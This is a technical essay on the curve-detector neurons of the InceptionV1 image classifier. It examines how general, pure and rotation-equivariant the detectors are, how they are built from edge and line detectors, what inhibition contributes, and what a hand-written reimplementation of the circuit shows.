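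Corners are only one alternative to curves, and nobody can test every possible shape. Still, causality is the best supported of the four claims, because some of the evidence comes from experiments in which the researcher controls everything in the image. Those experiments also don't depend on anyone judging whether a photograph contains a curve.

### Generality

Cammarata and colleagues rely mostly on the same drawings to support the claim that the neurons respond to many kinds of curve. They plotted each neuron's response as a heatmap, with the angle of the drawn curve along one axis and its curvature along the other. The responses formed a triangle because tightly curved drawings excited the neuron over a wide range of angles, and flatter ones over a narrow range.

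Geometry accounts for this shape. An arc of length $L$ and radius $r$ turns through

$$\Delta = \frac{L}{r}\ \text{radians}.$$

An arc 90 pixels long with a radius of 60 pixels turns through 1.5 radians, or about 86°. With a radius of 180 pixels, it turns through only 29°. The tighter arc covers a wider range of directions, so the experimenter can rotate it further before no part of it matches the neuron. This range extends to every curve angle for a full circle and disappears for a straight line. The triangle therefore fits the claim that the neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii. It also means that a later layer cannot determine the exact angle of a curve from a neuron's response unless the radius is known.

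The group also changed the colour of the drawings and compared outlines with filled shapes. These changes had little effect on the neurons' responses, consistent with the results from photographs. The neurons are not completely invariant to colour, though. The particular colours matter little, but Olah and colleagues report that curve detectors respond better when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. The feature visualizations also have bright, opposite hues on either side of the line.

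The heatmaps also showed a weakness. Their triangles broke up into wisps, where a barely perceptible change in angle or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues describe the curve detectors as "fragile and non-robust" and found the same problem as early as the edge detectors in conv2d1, the network's second layer. They found it by varying just two properties of a drawing, and they suspect that a search over all of the about 25,000 pixel values in the 91-by-91 patch that feeds a 3b neuron would find much more damaging changes.

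The neurons respond to a wide range of curves on average, but the response to any particular curve can depend on details that no person would notice. The label "curve detector" is therefore a good guide to which images will excite a neuron, but not to exactly how much.

Gorton (2024), who was not part of the original group, repeated some of this work in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Gorton drew curves with a range of angles and radii, and the known neurons again responded around their own angles. A widely available PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one normalisation step, which changed the network's behaviour significantly, so Gorton corrected it. The result supports the original measurements of angle and radius, but it has no bearing on the colour tests and does not show how much of the fragility is peculiar to this network.

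### Purity

Cammarata and colleagues treat weak responses to edges and corners as a natural extension of how the network detects curves, not a second function. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim easier to defend. Olah and colleagues define a pure feature as one that responds to a single underlying property of the image, and a neuron that fires a little for straight edges is pure only if "single" is read loosely. The experiments can test the narrower claim that these neurons aren't polysemantic in the way a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would be.

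Feature visualization partly supports the narrower claim. If a second kind of stimulus excited the neuron about as strongly as curves do, the diverse visualizations should have shown it. They could miss a stimulus that excites the neuron only weakly, so the dispute is about what makes 3b:379 fire weakly.

To find out, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images blind, with a fixed number from each band of 100 activation units. He used four groups:

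- Curve: the image has a curve at about the same angle as the feature visualization, and the curve crosses most of the image.
- Imperfect curve: the image has a similar curve with at least one significant defect. It may be too flat, slightly off angle or interrupted by a corner.
- Unrelated: the image has no curve.
- Opposing curve: the image has a curve more than 45° away from the feature visualization's.

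The labels separated cleanly by activation, and the neuron was highly selective for curves when it fired strongly. But many of the images that made it fire contained no curve according to the labels. Strong responses are so much rarer than weak ones that they aren't visible on a plot of how often each activation occurs. Most of the images that Cammarata labelled as curves also fall where the neuron fires weakly or not at all, because those cases are many orders of magnitude more common.

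The usual way to grade a detector is a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that are responses to curves, and recall is the share of curves that make it fire. Cammarata and colleagues did not publish one because cases in which the neuron barely fires, and potentially labelling errors, would dominate the recall.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron has an activation of 100 on 10% of image patches, of which 30% contain curves, and an activation of 500 on another 1%, of which 90% contain curves. It is silent on the remaining 89%. Patches that contain curves and make the neuron fire are then 0.10 × 30% + 0.01 × 90% = 3.9% of all patches. The recall is 81% if the labeller finds curves in 1% of the silent patches, but 47% if the labeller finds them in 5%. A few doubtful labels for faint curves in silent patches would therefore change our conclusion about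 the neuron.

The group's alternative, *contribution to expected value*, is the weighting by size and frequency from the previous section, which ignores the silent cases altogether. With $p(h)$ as before and $q(h)$ for the share of images at activation $h$ that contain curves, the share of the neuron's average output that comes from curves is

$$Q = \frac{\sum_h h\,p(h)\,q(h)}{\sum_h h\,p(h)}.$$

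In the invented example, the weak responses add 100 × 0.10 = 10 to the average output, and the strong ones add 500 × 0.01 = 5. Curves supply 30% of the 10 and 90% of the 5, for a total of 7.5 out of 15, or 50%. If every firing counted equally, curves would account for 3.9 of every 11 firings, or about 35%.

For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the expected value. Cammarata and colleagues call the measure conservative and consider 55% consistent with a neuron that detects curves. But the other 45% comes from images Cammarata put in the remaining two groups, and that is a lot for a neuron with only one function.

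The exponential tail makes the total sensitive to the weaker responses. If the activations above zero follow an exponential distribution with mean $s$, then responses above a threshold $t$ account for these shares:

$$\text{of firings: } e^{-t/s}, \qquad \text{of expected value: } \Bigl(1+\frac{t}{s}\Bigr)e^{-t/s}.$$

Responses more than three times the mean would make up 5% of firings and contribute 20% of the expected value, which is the neuron's average output. The other 80% would come from weaker responses, so the strong ones alone can't support the purity claim under this measure. The claim also depends heavily on whether Cammarata labelled the weaker responses correctly.

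### Can attribution correct the labels?

Cammarata and colleagues attribute the unexplained 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. As evidence of labelling errors, they cite attribution pictures that show subtle curves in many images Cammarata had put in other groups. He could easily have missed these curves, since afterimages had made faint ones hard for him to judge. The researchers suggest that 3b:379 may be a superhuman curve detector in such cases.

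Attribution uses the network's own activations and weights, so it doesn't depend on the labeller, but it is much less independent of the hypothesis that 3b:379 detects curves. The neurons in 3a that matter most to 3b:379 are mainly simpler curve detectors and line detectors, and anything that makes 3b:379 fire probably acts largely through them. The picture would therefore tend to show arcs and lines whether the photograph contained a faint curve or a chance arrangement of edges that excited the same neurons. The pictures also include inhibition, so a curve in one may have lowered the response.

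This makes it hard to tell a superhuman curve detector from one that misfires on noise, since both would produce the same attribution pictures. A more direct check would be to paint over the supposed curve in the photograph and see whether the neuron stops firing. Labels from several people who had never seen the neuron's feature visualization would also help, since one author made all the existing labels.

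It is reasonable to worry about a hidden function. In tests on drawings, neuron 4a:406, one layer later, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, except that it also responds unexpectedly at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is better described as a detector for tilted circles. Cammarata and colleagues found nothing similar for 3b:379, and they conclude that any second function must be rare. The photographs support this conclusion where the neuron fires strongly. For weak responses it is plausible but unproven, because it relies on one person's labels for one neuron, corrected by a method that already assumes much of the answer.

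### Combing

Curve detectors respond somewhat more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, both inwards and outwards, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues call this *combing*, and it bears on how purely the detectors respond to curves. It is easiest to see in the feature visualizations, and it also occurs in line detectors and in nearly every shape detector derived from lines.

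The group saw combing in curve detectors from many models, including some trained to recognise places instead of objects, so it does not seem to be an accident of InceptionV1's training. They also mention weak evidence from biology. Another team searched for images that excite a neuron in a macaque's V4, a visual area of the brain, and one of the most effective was a circular shape with lines sticking outwards.

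Several explanations are on offer, and none is clearly ahead:

- Many curves in the modern world come with perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face.
- Combing might let later layers use curve detectors to help detect fur.
- Perpendicular lines may make a curve stand out more than a plain background does. This would fit with the finding that curves at opposing angles push the neuron's value down the furthest.
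- Combing may be a side effect of the way the network builds these detectors. A curve detector has to ignore repeating textures, and it seems to do so partly through weak inhibition from lines that run parallel to the curve. Edge detectors in conv2d1 are inhibited by perpendicular lines. Excitation from perpendicular lines could therefore be a cheap way to obtain inhibition with a limit on it, because an earlier neuron that the ReLU has already silenced cannot fall any lower.

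Only the fur explanation would give the neurons something like a second function. If the first explanation is right, the neurons use clock marks and spokes as extra evidence for a curve. That would also slightly weaken the causal claim, because part of the response would come from something that only tends to accompany curves. But the effect is small compared with that of the curve, and simple drawn curves excite the neurons very strongly.

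Combing also caused a problem in a prototype that Cammarata and colleagues built to trace curves in photographs using the curve neurons. The prototype drew unwanted perpendicular lines along the edges it traced. They thought editing the neurons' weights might remove these lines, but they still expected existing curve-tracing algorithms to do better than the prototype.

### Family

We can test whether the neurons form a family by comparing how they respond to the same curves at different angles. When the group rotated photographs, each neuron's response followed a bell curve centred on its own preferred angle, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started. If the ten neurons were evenly spaced, neighbours would be 36° apart. 3b:379 barely responds to curves about 45° from its preferred angle, so if the others are similar, each covers a range of about 90° and would easily overlap with its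 neighbours.

The spacing is uneven, as a *radial tuning curve* shows. This plots a neuron's response to each stimulus as a distance from the centre, in the direction of the stimulus's angle, so a family of curve detectors looks like the petals of a flower. (*Curve Detectors* introduced this plot, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses it to show that curve features in vision transformers each respond at a specific angle.) The petals for 3b leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other neurons in the layer, which respond to curves at two different angles, help fill the gaps, and Gorton found more curve detectors there by looking at combinations of neurons. The claim that the ten neurons cover every angle is therefore too strong if it refers to those ten alone.

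The plots also show that the ten curve detectors in 3b distinguish a curve from the same curve upside down. Curve detectors in the two layers before it, conv2d2 and 3a, also respond weakly to curves turned by 180°, an effect that Cammarata and colleagues call an *echo*. The neurons in 3b have no echoes. A pure line detector couldn't make this distinction, because a straight line looks the same after half a turn.

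The OpenAI group put the family together by hand, which raises the question of whether it is a real group or just a convenient one. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, used an automatic method on the whole of 3b. It starts with 16 rotations of each image and the mirror image of each, 32 versions in all. A relative of the sparse autoencoder then learns to predict the layer's activity for all 32 versions from its activity for the original. Each feature it learns is a list of 32 blocks of numbers, one per version, and rotating or flipping a feature means reordering its blocks. The similarity of two features $\mathbf f_i$ and $\mathbf f_j$ is the best match over every such reordering $g$:

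$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\,\cos\bigl(\mathbf f_i,\;g(\mathbf f_j)\bigr).$$

Two curve features at different angles therefore count as nearly identical. Grouping features this way produced clusters that largely match the families people had proposed for the layer, and these clusters were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

The blocks within a single feature also show its symmetry. The curve features matched themselves only after a 360° turn, while a line feature matched itself after 180°. This agrees with the radial tuning curves and doesn't depend on the labels or the drawings. However, the sample is small. Gorton displays only three features of decreasing curvature, and they are combinations of neurons, not the ten neurons themselves.

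*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) raises a more basic objection to the idea of a family. It argues that the separate curve detectors are slices of a single continuous feature. On this view, the activations for curves at different angles form a loop, ordered by angle, and each neuron responds to one stretch of it.

To test this, they used a method that can assign a feature a block of several directions in place of just one. They allowed the block 16 dimensions and drew curves at every angle. A single block stayed active all the way round. As the angle $\theta$ increased, the block's contribution to the layer's activity, $\mathbf m(\theta)$, traced a closed path, which they split into waves:

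$$\mathbf m(\theta) = \mathbf m_0 + \sum_{\omega\ge 1}\bigl(\mathbf a_\omega\cos\omega\theta + \mathbf b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\bigr).$$

The $\omega=1$ wave, which repeats every 360°, accounted for 59% of the variance. The waves that repeat every 180° and 120° accounted for 18% and 12%, respectively. Fel and colleagues suggest that curve neurons that respond again after half a turn read from the 180° wave.

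A few shared waves are enough to produce narrow tuning. $\cos\theta$ alone stays positive until the curve is 90° from the preferred angle. With equal weights, chosen only for illustration, the sum $\cos\theta+\cos 2\theta+\cos 3\theta$ falls from 3 at the preferred angle to zero at 45°. Shifting this sum to ten different angles would produce ten bumps much like those in the joint tuning experiment.

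Fel and colleagues chose these neurons to check their own method because they regarded it as already known whether the neurons detect curves, so this result is not a new test of that question. Enough waves can also describe any repeating pattern, so finding some proves little. They therefore compare their result with a random baseline and report that the concentration in the first three waves is far from random.

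If they are right, the individual tuning curves are still correct, but the number ten is no longer significant. The network would represent the angle of a curve as a continuous quantity, and the gaps in the radial plot would be angles at which no single neuron's response peaks, though the layer would still represent them.

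## How does the network build a curve detector from edges?

A curve detector in 3b receives the outputs of 3a, which receives the outputs of conv2d2, and so on back to the pixels. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traced this chain for the curve family. Broadly, the first layer detects short edges, the next few layers join edges into lines and small curves, and 3b joins those into larger curves. The network builds a detector for a new shape mainly by placing simpler detectors along the shape's outline.

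### Finding a path through the weights

The chain is short, but it contains a lot of weights. Layer 3a has 256 neurons, so a single curve detector in 3b has 256 multiplied-out grids of 25 cells each, or 6,400 weights, and the neurons in 3a have grids of their own. To decide where to start, the OpenAI group ranked earlier neurons by the overall size of their grids. For the grid $W_c$ from earlier neuron $c$, the size is

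$$\lVert W_c\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} W_c(i,j)^2}.$$

Squaring the weights means that excitation and inhibition both count.

The group illustrated the circuit mainly with a *decomposed feature visualization*, which Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes as a set of grids that display amplified weights from earlier layers to the neuron under study. An ordinary feature visualization is a single image for the whole neuron, whereas the grids let the researcher compare what each layer contributes.

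*Visualizing Weights* describes a closely related method that works on one cell of the grid at a time. The researcher takes the weights from all the earlier neurons at that cell and synthesises an image that excites those neurons in proportion to their weights. For a car detector, this produced windows in the upper cells and wheels in the lower ones. The method fails where a neuron responds to two very different things at the same position, because each cell has only one image.

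Rabiza reports that Cammarata and colleagues repeated the decomposition neuron by neuron, labelled what they found and sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families. They could then draw a diagram of connections between families instead of between hundreds of neurons. The diagram is only as good as the families, which the group sorted by judgement. They suspected that some families in early vision were real and regarded others as categories of convenience, and they had looked at some neurons for only a few minutes. The rotation experiments and Gorton's automatic clusters give the curve family stronger support than most.

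### From stripes to small curves

| Layer | Detectors on the way to curves | What they add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters | An edge at one angle, with a fixed dark side and bright side |
| conv2d1 | Complex Gabors | The same edge whichever side is dark, with some tolerance for its position |
| conv2d2 | Early lines, concentric curves, combed edges | Single longer lines and the first small curves |
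| 3a | Lines, early curves | Curves that no longer need to be concentric |
| 3b | Curve detectors | Larger curves, with no response to the same curve upside down |

A *Gabor filter* is a grid of weights with parallel stripes, alternately positive and negative, that fade out towards the edges. An idealised one has the formula

$$G(x,y) = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\,\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi}{\lambda}(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta)+\phi\Bigr),$$

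where $\theta$ sets the angle, $\lambda$ the spacing of the stripes, $\sigma$ the size of the patch and $\phi$ the position of the stripes within it. The filters in InceptionV1 are messier than this, and messier than those in other vision networks. The OpenAI group thought the training signal might not have reached the first layer very well.

A single Gabor filter detects an edge only at some positions. If the edge shifts by half the spacing of the filter's stripes, its bright side falls on negative weights, the sum turns negative and the ReLU outputs zero. But Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, so one filter fires where the other doesn't.

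The next layer combines pairs of edge detectors that respond to opposite changes in brightness. The toy edge detector from the first section, with weights −1, 0, 1 in every row, outputs 25 for an edge from dark to bright and 0 for the reverse. A partner with weights 1, 0, −1 and the same bias outputs 0 for the first edge and 25 for the second. A neuron that sums their outputs gives 25 for either edge and still gives 0 for a blank patch. The group calls such neurons *complex Gabors* because they resemble complex cells in the visual cortex. Later detectors can build on them without separate versions for dark-on-light and light-on-dark.

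*Curve Circuits* describes a stage of "proto-lines" between the Gabor filters and the line detectors. About a quarter of the units in conv2d2 fit this description. They respond more strongly to one longer line than to a Gabor's stripes, but they still fire moderately for incomplete versions of a line, such as a small curve that touches it.

The layer's curve detectors come in two types. *Concentric curves* respond most strongly to several nested curves with the same angle and increasing radii. The group believes they help later detectors tolerate a wide range of radii, which is plausible because a neuron that responds to nested curves already responds to several radii at once. *Combed edges* respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out at right angles, and contribute to the combing in later curve detectors.

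Layer 3a has curve detectors, which *Zoom In* calls early curve detectors, that respond to a single arc and look much like those in 3b. Together with the line detectors in 3a, they provide most of the input to the 3b curve detectors. This helps explain the weak responses to straight edges in the last section, since a straight edge excites some of the line detectors that feed a curve detector. We should expect that response even if the network has no separate use for it.

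### Reading one grid

Take a 3b neuron that detects arches, or curves shaped like ∩, and the neuron in 3a that detects smaller arches. The grid of weights between them could look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
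| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights form an arch, with small negative weights or zeros around it. They interpret this pattern as a search for a "tangent curve" at every point, meaning a small curve that runs in the same direction as the large one where they touch.

Suppose the picture contains an arch in the right place, and the early detector outputs 10 at each of the five cells with positive weights. The contribution to the 3b neuron is 10 × (2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 110. If the arch moves up one row, all five responses are multiplied by −1 and the contribution falls to −50. If it moves down two rows, the contribution is zero. The 3b neuron therefore responds to small arches only when they line up into a larger one.

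The grid from the early detector for the opposite curve, ∪, is negative at every point along the arch. For example, its weights might be −2 in the same five cells and zero elsewhere. If a wavy texture makes both early detectors output 10 in every cell, the first grid, whose weights add up to 3, contributes 30, which could be enough to make the neuron fire. The second contributes −100, so the total is −70 and the neuron doesn't fire. Inhibition from opposing curves can therefore keep the neuron from firing on a busy texture, even though the texture contains many small arches.

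The weight grids for early detectors at slightly different angles are lopsided. The left end of an arch slopes upwards to the right, so it matches a small arch tilted anticlockwise better than the right end does. Olah and colleagues often found stronger positive weights on the side of the curve where the two detectors were better aligned. This pattern, which they could find without labelling any photographs, is hard to explain if the neurons detect something other than curves.

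### Echoes

Because of the echoes described in the last section, a detector for ∩ in conv2d2 or 3a also fires a little for ∪.

Geometry may account for part of this. An arch and its upside-down version can touch at the middle, where they run in exactly the same direction, and they separate slowly from there. If both have radius $r$, the gap between them at a horizontal distance $x$ from the point of contact is

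$$d = 2\bigl(r-\sqrt{r^2-x^2}\bigr).$$

For a radius of 60 pixels, the gap between the two curves is only 1.5 pixels at the edge of conv2d2's 19-pixel receptive field, so a detector there receives almost the same input from both. The gap grows to about 15 pixels at the edge of 3a's 59-pixel field and about 42 at the edge of 3b's 91-pixel field. Pixels near the edge of a receptive field have little influence, so the useful gap in 3a is smaller than 15 pixels, but geometry alone still doesn't explain why the echoes last into that layer.

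Inhibition from opposing early curves plausibly removes the echoes in 3b, since an upside-down curve excites exactly the early detectors that have negative weights. But Olah and colleagues describe these weights without testing whether they have this effect. One test would be to set the negative weights to zero and check whether the echoes return.

### Equivariance

Rotating the arch detector a quarter-turn clockwise gives a detector for curves shaped like a closing bracket. The grid of weights from the early detector for that shape to this one looks like the table above rotated the same way, with the positive weights running down column 4 and bending into column 3 at both ends. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows this for four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart. Early curve detectors at the same angle excite each one, those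 at the opposite angle inhibit it, and the layout of the weights rotates with the detector.

They call the pattern *equivariance*, a term from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A function $f$ is equivariant if, for every transformation $g$ in some set,

$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x).$$

Here, $x$ is the image around one position, $f(x)$ is the list of responses from the ten curve detectors and $g$ is a rotation by some number of 36° steps. The left-hand side is the list of responses to the rotated image, and the right-hand side is the list of responses to the original image with each response moved along the list. Suppose a curve produces the responses 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2. If the detectors are equivariant, rotating the image by one step produces 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

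Convolutional networks have this property for shifts by design: apart from the effects of pooling and strides, moving the picture moves the pattern of activations. Nothing in InceptionV1's design requires it for rotation. The network learned rotated copies of the same detector, along with weights that have matching symmetry. If $a$ is an earlier detector, $b$ a later one and $p$ a position in the grid between them, the symmetry is

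$$W_{g(a)\to g(b)}(R_g\,p) = W_{a\to b}(p),$$

where $R_g$ rotates the position. With ten detectors in each of two layers, there are 100 grids between them. Perfect symmetry would make these rotated copies of just ten, one for each possible difference in angle. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function repeated throughout a computer program, which a reader needs to understand only once.

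The real symmetry is looser than this example suggests. Olah and colleagues picked the four detectors for their clean weights and even spacing. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36° apart, and no multiple of 36° equals 90°, so a family of ten that includes four detectors at right angles can't be evenly spaced. A square grid also rotates exactly onto itself only in quarter-turns. Olah and colleagues warn that a family can be missing some rotated copies, and that one neuron may be wired slightly differently from the rest. Someone who studies only one member could miss such an exception.

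To check that they weren't fooling themselves, Olah and colleagues trained another network on ImageNet and forced half of its neurons to have 16 rotated copies. They made no effort to tune it, and its accuracy was "abysmal", but it learned counterparts to several families from 3b, including curve detectors and boundary detectors. They count this as a successful prediction. The design guaranteed families of rotated neurons but didn't determine which features they would detect, so the evidence is that the network learned these particular features.

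The circuit has a symmetry in hue as well as in rotation. Line detectors in early vision receive input from neurons that respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. A horizontal line detector has positive weights from these neurons when the boundary between the hues is horizontal and negative weights when it is vertical, whatever the hues are. For line detectors at other orientations, the weights rotate with the line. Since curve detectors build on line detectors, this wiring might be why they respond better when the two sides of a curve differ in colour, though the particular colours make little difference.

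The continuous feature that Fel and colleagues propose would also be equivariant, without needing ten separate copies. If the picture turns by an angle $\varphi$, a wave that repeats $\omega$ times per full turn shifts by $\omega\varphi$ within its own cycle. The network could then represent any rotation, including those between the 36° steps. Olah and colleagues allow for this possibility, since they treat rotated copies of neurons as one of many ways a network could be equivariant.

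### What the network does with curves

Curve detectors at every angle can combine into a detector that ignores rotation. To build a circle detector, the network needs each curve in its proper place around a ring: ∩ at the top, ∪ at the bottom and the two brackets at the sides. Write $\theta$ for the direction in which a curve bulges and $p_\theta$ for a cell that lies in that direction from the centre of the grid. Then the weights have the pattern

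$$\text{circle: } W_\theta(p_\theta) > 0, \qquad \text{evolute: } W_\theta(p_{\theta+180^\circ}) > 0.$$

*Evolute* is the OpenAI group's term for a shape whose curves face away from the middle, like two brackets back to back. An evolute detector uses the same curve detectors as a circle detector, but with each one on the opposite side of the ring.

Olah and colleagues found the same arrangement at several scales. Small curve detectors in conv2d2 feed into a small circle detector in 3a, medium curve detectors in 3a feed into a medium evolute detector in 3b, and the curve detectors in 3b feed into large circle and evolute detectors in 4a. The curve detectors in 3a also feed into detectors for other shapes in 3b, such as spirals and S-shapes.

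The sixth of Olah and colleagues' seven arguments for curve detectors is that later neurons use them to detect circles. This argument is partly circular, because it assumes that the later neurons detect circles, and the evidence for that comes from the same methods. But if the supposed curve detectors responded to something unrelated to curves, it would be hard to explain why their weights form a ring with every angle in its correct place.

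A circle detector that only added up arcs would probably respond to some squares too, since a corner is tangent to an arc at its ends. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) examines this problem in AlexNet, an older image classifier, where neuron conv4:53 appears to detect concentric circles. The method removes connections from the network while trying to keep the parts of the circuit that account for the neuron's response to chosen images. Tests with drawn corners of different sizes and angles revealed parts of the circuit that inhibit the response to corners, with separable parts for different angles. A circle detector can therefore be more selective than the curve detectors that feed it, because negative weights let it reject shapes that they partly respond to.

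In InceptionV1, 4a is the first layer that builds three-dimensional geometry. It contains spiral detectors, more boundary detectors and several neurons that look like curve detectors, many of them in the 5x5 branch, which seems to specialise in 3D shape. The OpenAI group thinks most of the apparent curve detectors are better described by the objects they respond to. For example, 4a:406 responds to the tops of cups and pans. It also responds unexpectedly at two other angles, possibly because a tilted rim is an ellipse, which curves in every direction and bends most sharply at its two ends.

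The group uses neuron 4a:406 to show that interpretation can be subjective. In most of the network, abstract shapes and everyday objects are separate kinds of feature, but in 4a a researcher has to decide which description fits better. The weights don't determine whether 4a:406 should be called a tilted-circle detector or a cup-top detector.

### What the account leaves out

"Lines and early curves build curves" summarizes the excitation well but leaves out the inhibition. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, call explanations that list only an object's parts "fundamentally incomplete". They point out that about half of the weights in a typical network are negative, and that the ReLU gives these a different role from the positive ones. They argue that inhibition lets a network build detectors that respond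 selectively, and report supporting evidence from experiments that cut inhibitory connections. Their objection applies less to the fuller account in *Zoom In*, which includes inhibition from opposing curves, though this is only one of many sources of inhibition.

*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) offers a way to study the rest, with 3b:379 as its example. It splits the attribution for an image into a positive total and a negative total:

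$$S^+ = \sum_{A_c(i,j)>0} A_c(i,j), \qquad S^- = \sum_{A_c(i,j)<0} \lvert A_c(i,j)\rvert.$$

The neuron's value before the ReLU depends on the difference between excitation and inhibition. A value of 100 could come from 150 of excitation and 50 of inhibition, or from 1,000 and 900, and we can't tell which from the activation alone. In some images, the excitation and inhibition of 3b:379 come from different places. In others, they come from different channels at the same place, so a map of only where the neuron gets its input would not show the conflict.

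The small weights are a bigger gap. The OpenAI group's interactive diagrams show the 50 earlier neurons most strongly connected to each neuron, which leaves out about 200 of the 256 in 3a. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the small weights contribute, but they suspect the contribution could be important. Multiplying weights across several layers doesn't solve the problem, because it often produces smooth patterns resembling electron orbitals, which they don't know how to interpret. A circuit made of single neurons also omits the extra curve detectors that Gorton found in combinations of neurons.

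The multiplied-out grids also ignore the bottleneck's ReLU, which matters most for inhibition. Suppose an opposing early curve raises a bottleneck channel by 2, and that channel has a weight of −3 to the curve detector. The multiplied-out weight is −6, and the curve detector's input does fall by 6. Now suppose the early curve lowers the channel by 2, and the channel's weight is 3. The multiplied-out weight is again −6, but the effect depends on what else is in the image. If something else has already raised the channel to 5, it falls to 3 and the curve detector's input falls by 6. If the channel is already at zero, the early curve has no effect.

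A negative weight in the published grids could therefore mean that an opposing curve actively suppresses the detector, or only that the curve can cancel support from elsewhere. The photographs give some evidence of active suppression in 3b:379, because opposing curves push its value below the level for images with no curve. They don't show how much of the suppression comes from the early curve detectors and how much from the many small, unexplained weights.

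## Can a person write curve detectors by hand, and what would that prove?

In his 2020 talk, Olah asked how the group could know it wasn't fooling itself, and offered two checks. One was to edit a circuit and see whether the network's behaviour changes. The other was to write the weights of a blank network by hand, following the group's explanation of the circuit. If the explanation leaves out an essential step, the new network shouldn't detect curves.

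### The hand-written network

Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors. He called it a "clean room reimplementation", a software term for rewriting a program without looking at its code. He had studied InceptionV1's weights for a long time, but he did not look at them while setting the new ones, so the program contains only what he had understood. Cammarata later expanded the network for *Curve Circuits*.

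The circuit has about 50,000 parameters. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said this was probably the largest circuit the group had carefully understood. A short program can produce so many weights because most of them are rotated copies of others. Because of this symmetry, a person only has to understand the equivalent of about 1,000 weights.

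Cammarata and colleagues tested the hand-written neurons by showing them and InceptionV1's neurons the same drawn curves, varying the radius and angle. They report that the hand-written neurons "approximate" InceptionV1's across the range. Olah and colleagues had written in *Zoom In* that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the originals. Both phrases leave the size of the remaining differences unclear.

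The hand-written neurons are less robust to colour and texture than the originals, so a comparison that varies only radius and angle tests them under the conditions they handle best. Their lower robustness may be partly due to wiring that the explanation describes only loosely, such as the inputs that natural line detectors receive from neurons tuned to hue.

### A toy curve detector

A much smaller example shows what writing a detector by hand involves. Suppose we want to detect the top of a circle, ∩, from line units at three positions: left, centre and right. Each position has one unit each for rising, level and falling lines. A unit outputs 1 if its line is present and 0 otherwise.

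The top of a circle rises on the left, runs level at the centre and falls on the right. Each of these tangents gets a weight of +1 at its own position. The opposite tangent gets −1 on the left and right.

| Line unit | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Level | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Falling | −1 | 0 | +1 |

With a bias of −0.5, an arc gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5. A horizontal line matches only at the centre and gives 0.5. The opposing arc, ∪, falls on the left and rises on the right, so it gives −1 + 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The real neurons rank these shapes in the same order. In both the toy and 3b:379, the opposing arc scores lower than a blank patch before the ReLU. The toy gives −0.5 for a blank patch.

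One formula generates all nine weights. If $\theta$ is the angle of a line unit and $\tau_p$ is the angle of the arc's tangent at position $p$, then

$$W_p(\theta) = \cos 2(\theta-\tau_p), \qquad \tau_{\text{left}}=45^\circ,\quad \tau_{\text{centre}}=0^\circ,\quad \tau_{\text{right}}=-45^\circ.$$

The 2 is there because a line looks the same after half a turn. Rotating the positions and tangents together gives the weights for a curve at another angle, so a program needs only this rule and a loop over angles to generate a whole family of curve detectors. The real circuit is more complicated because it also uses early curve detectors and must build its line units from pixels.

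### Two detectors that pass the same test

In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah presents rewriting the entire circuit as the furthest that testing of curve detectors went. Rewriting the circuit is a demanding test of whether a person understands an algorithm, but it doesn't test whether InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, and the toy can show why.

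Another way to detect the same arc uses no negative weights. Each of the three matching tangents gets a weight of +1.25, a level line at the left or right gets +0.25, and the bias is −1.25. The table compares the outputs after the ReLU.

| Stimulus | With inhibition | Without inhibition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arc | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sharp peak (rising left, falling right, nothing at the centre) | 1.5 | 1.25 |
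| Horizontal line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rising line | 0 | 0 |
| Opposing arc | 0 | 0 |
| Busy texture (all nine line units fire) | 0.5 | 3 |

The two detectors respond almost identically to clean drawings. They respond very differently to a busy texture, where the one without inhibition fires more strongly than it does for an arc. If a researcher rebuilt a trained network's curve detector but left out its inhibition, the copy would seem correct when tested on drawn curves. Comparing the values before the ReLU would help, because the opposing arc gives −1.5 in the detector with inhibition and 0 in the one without.

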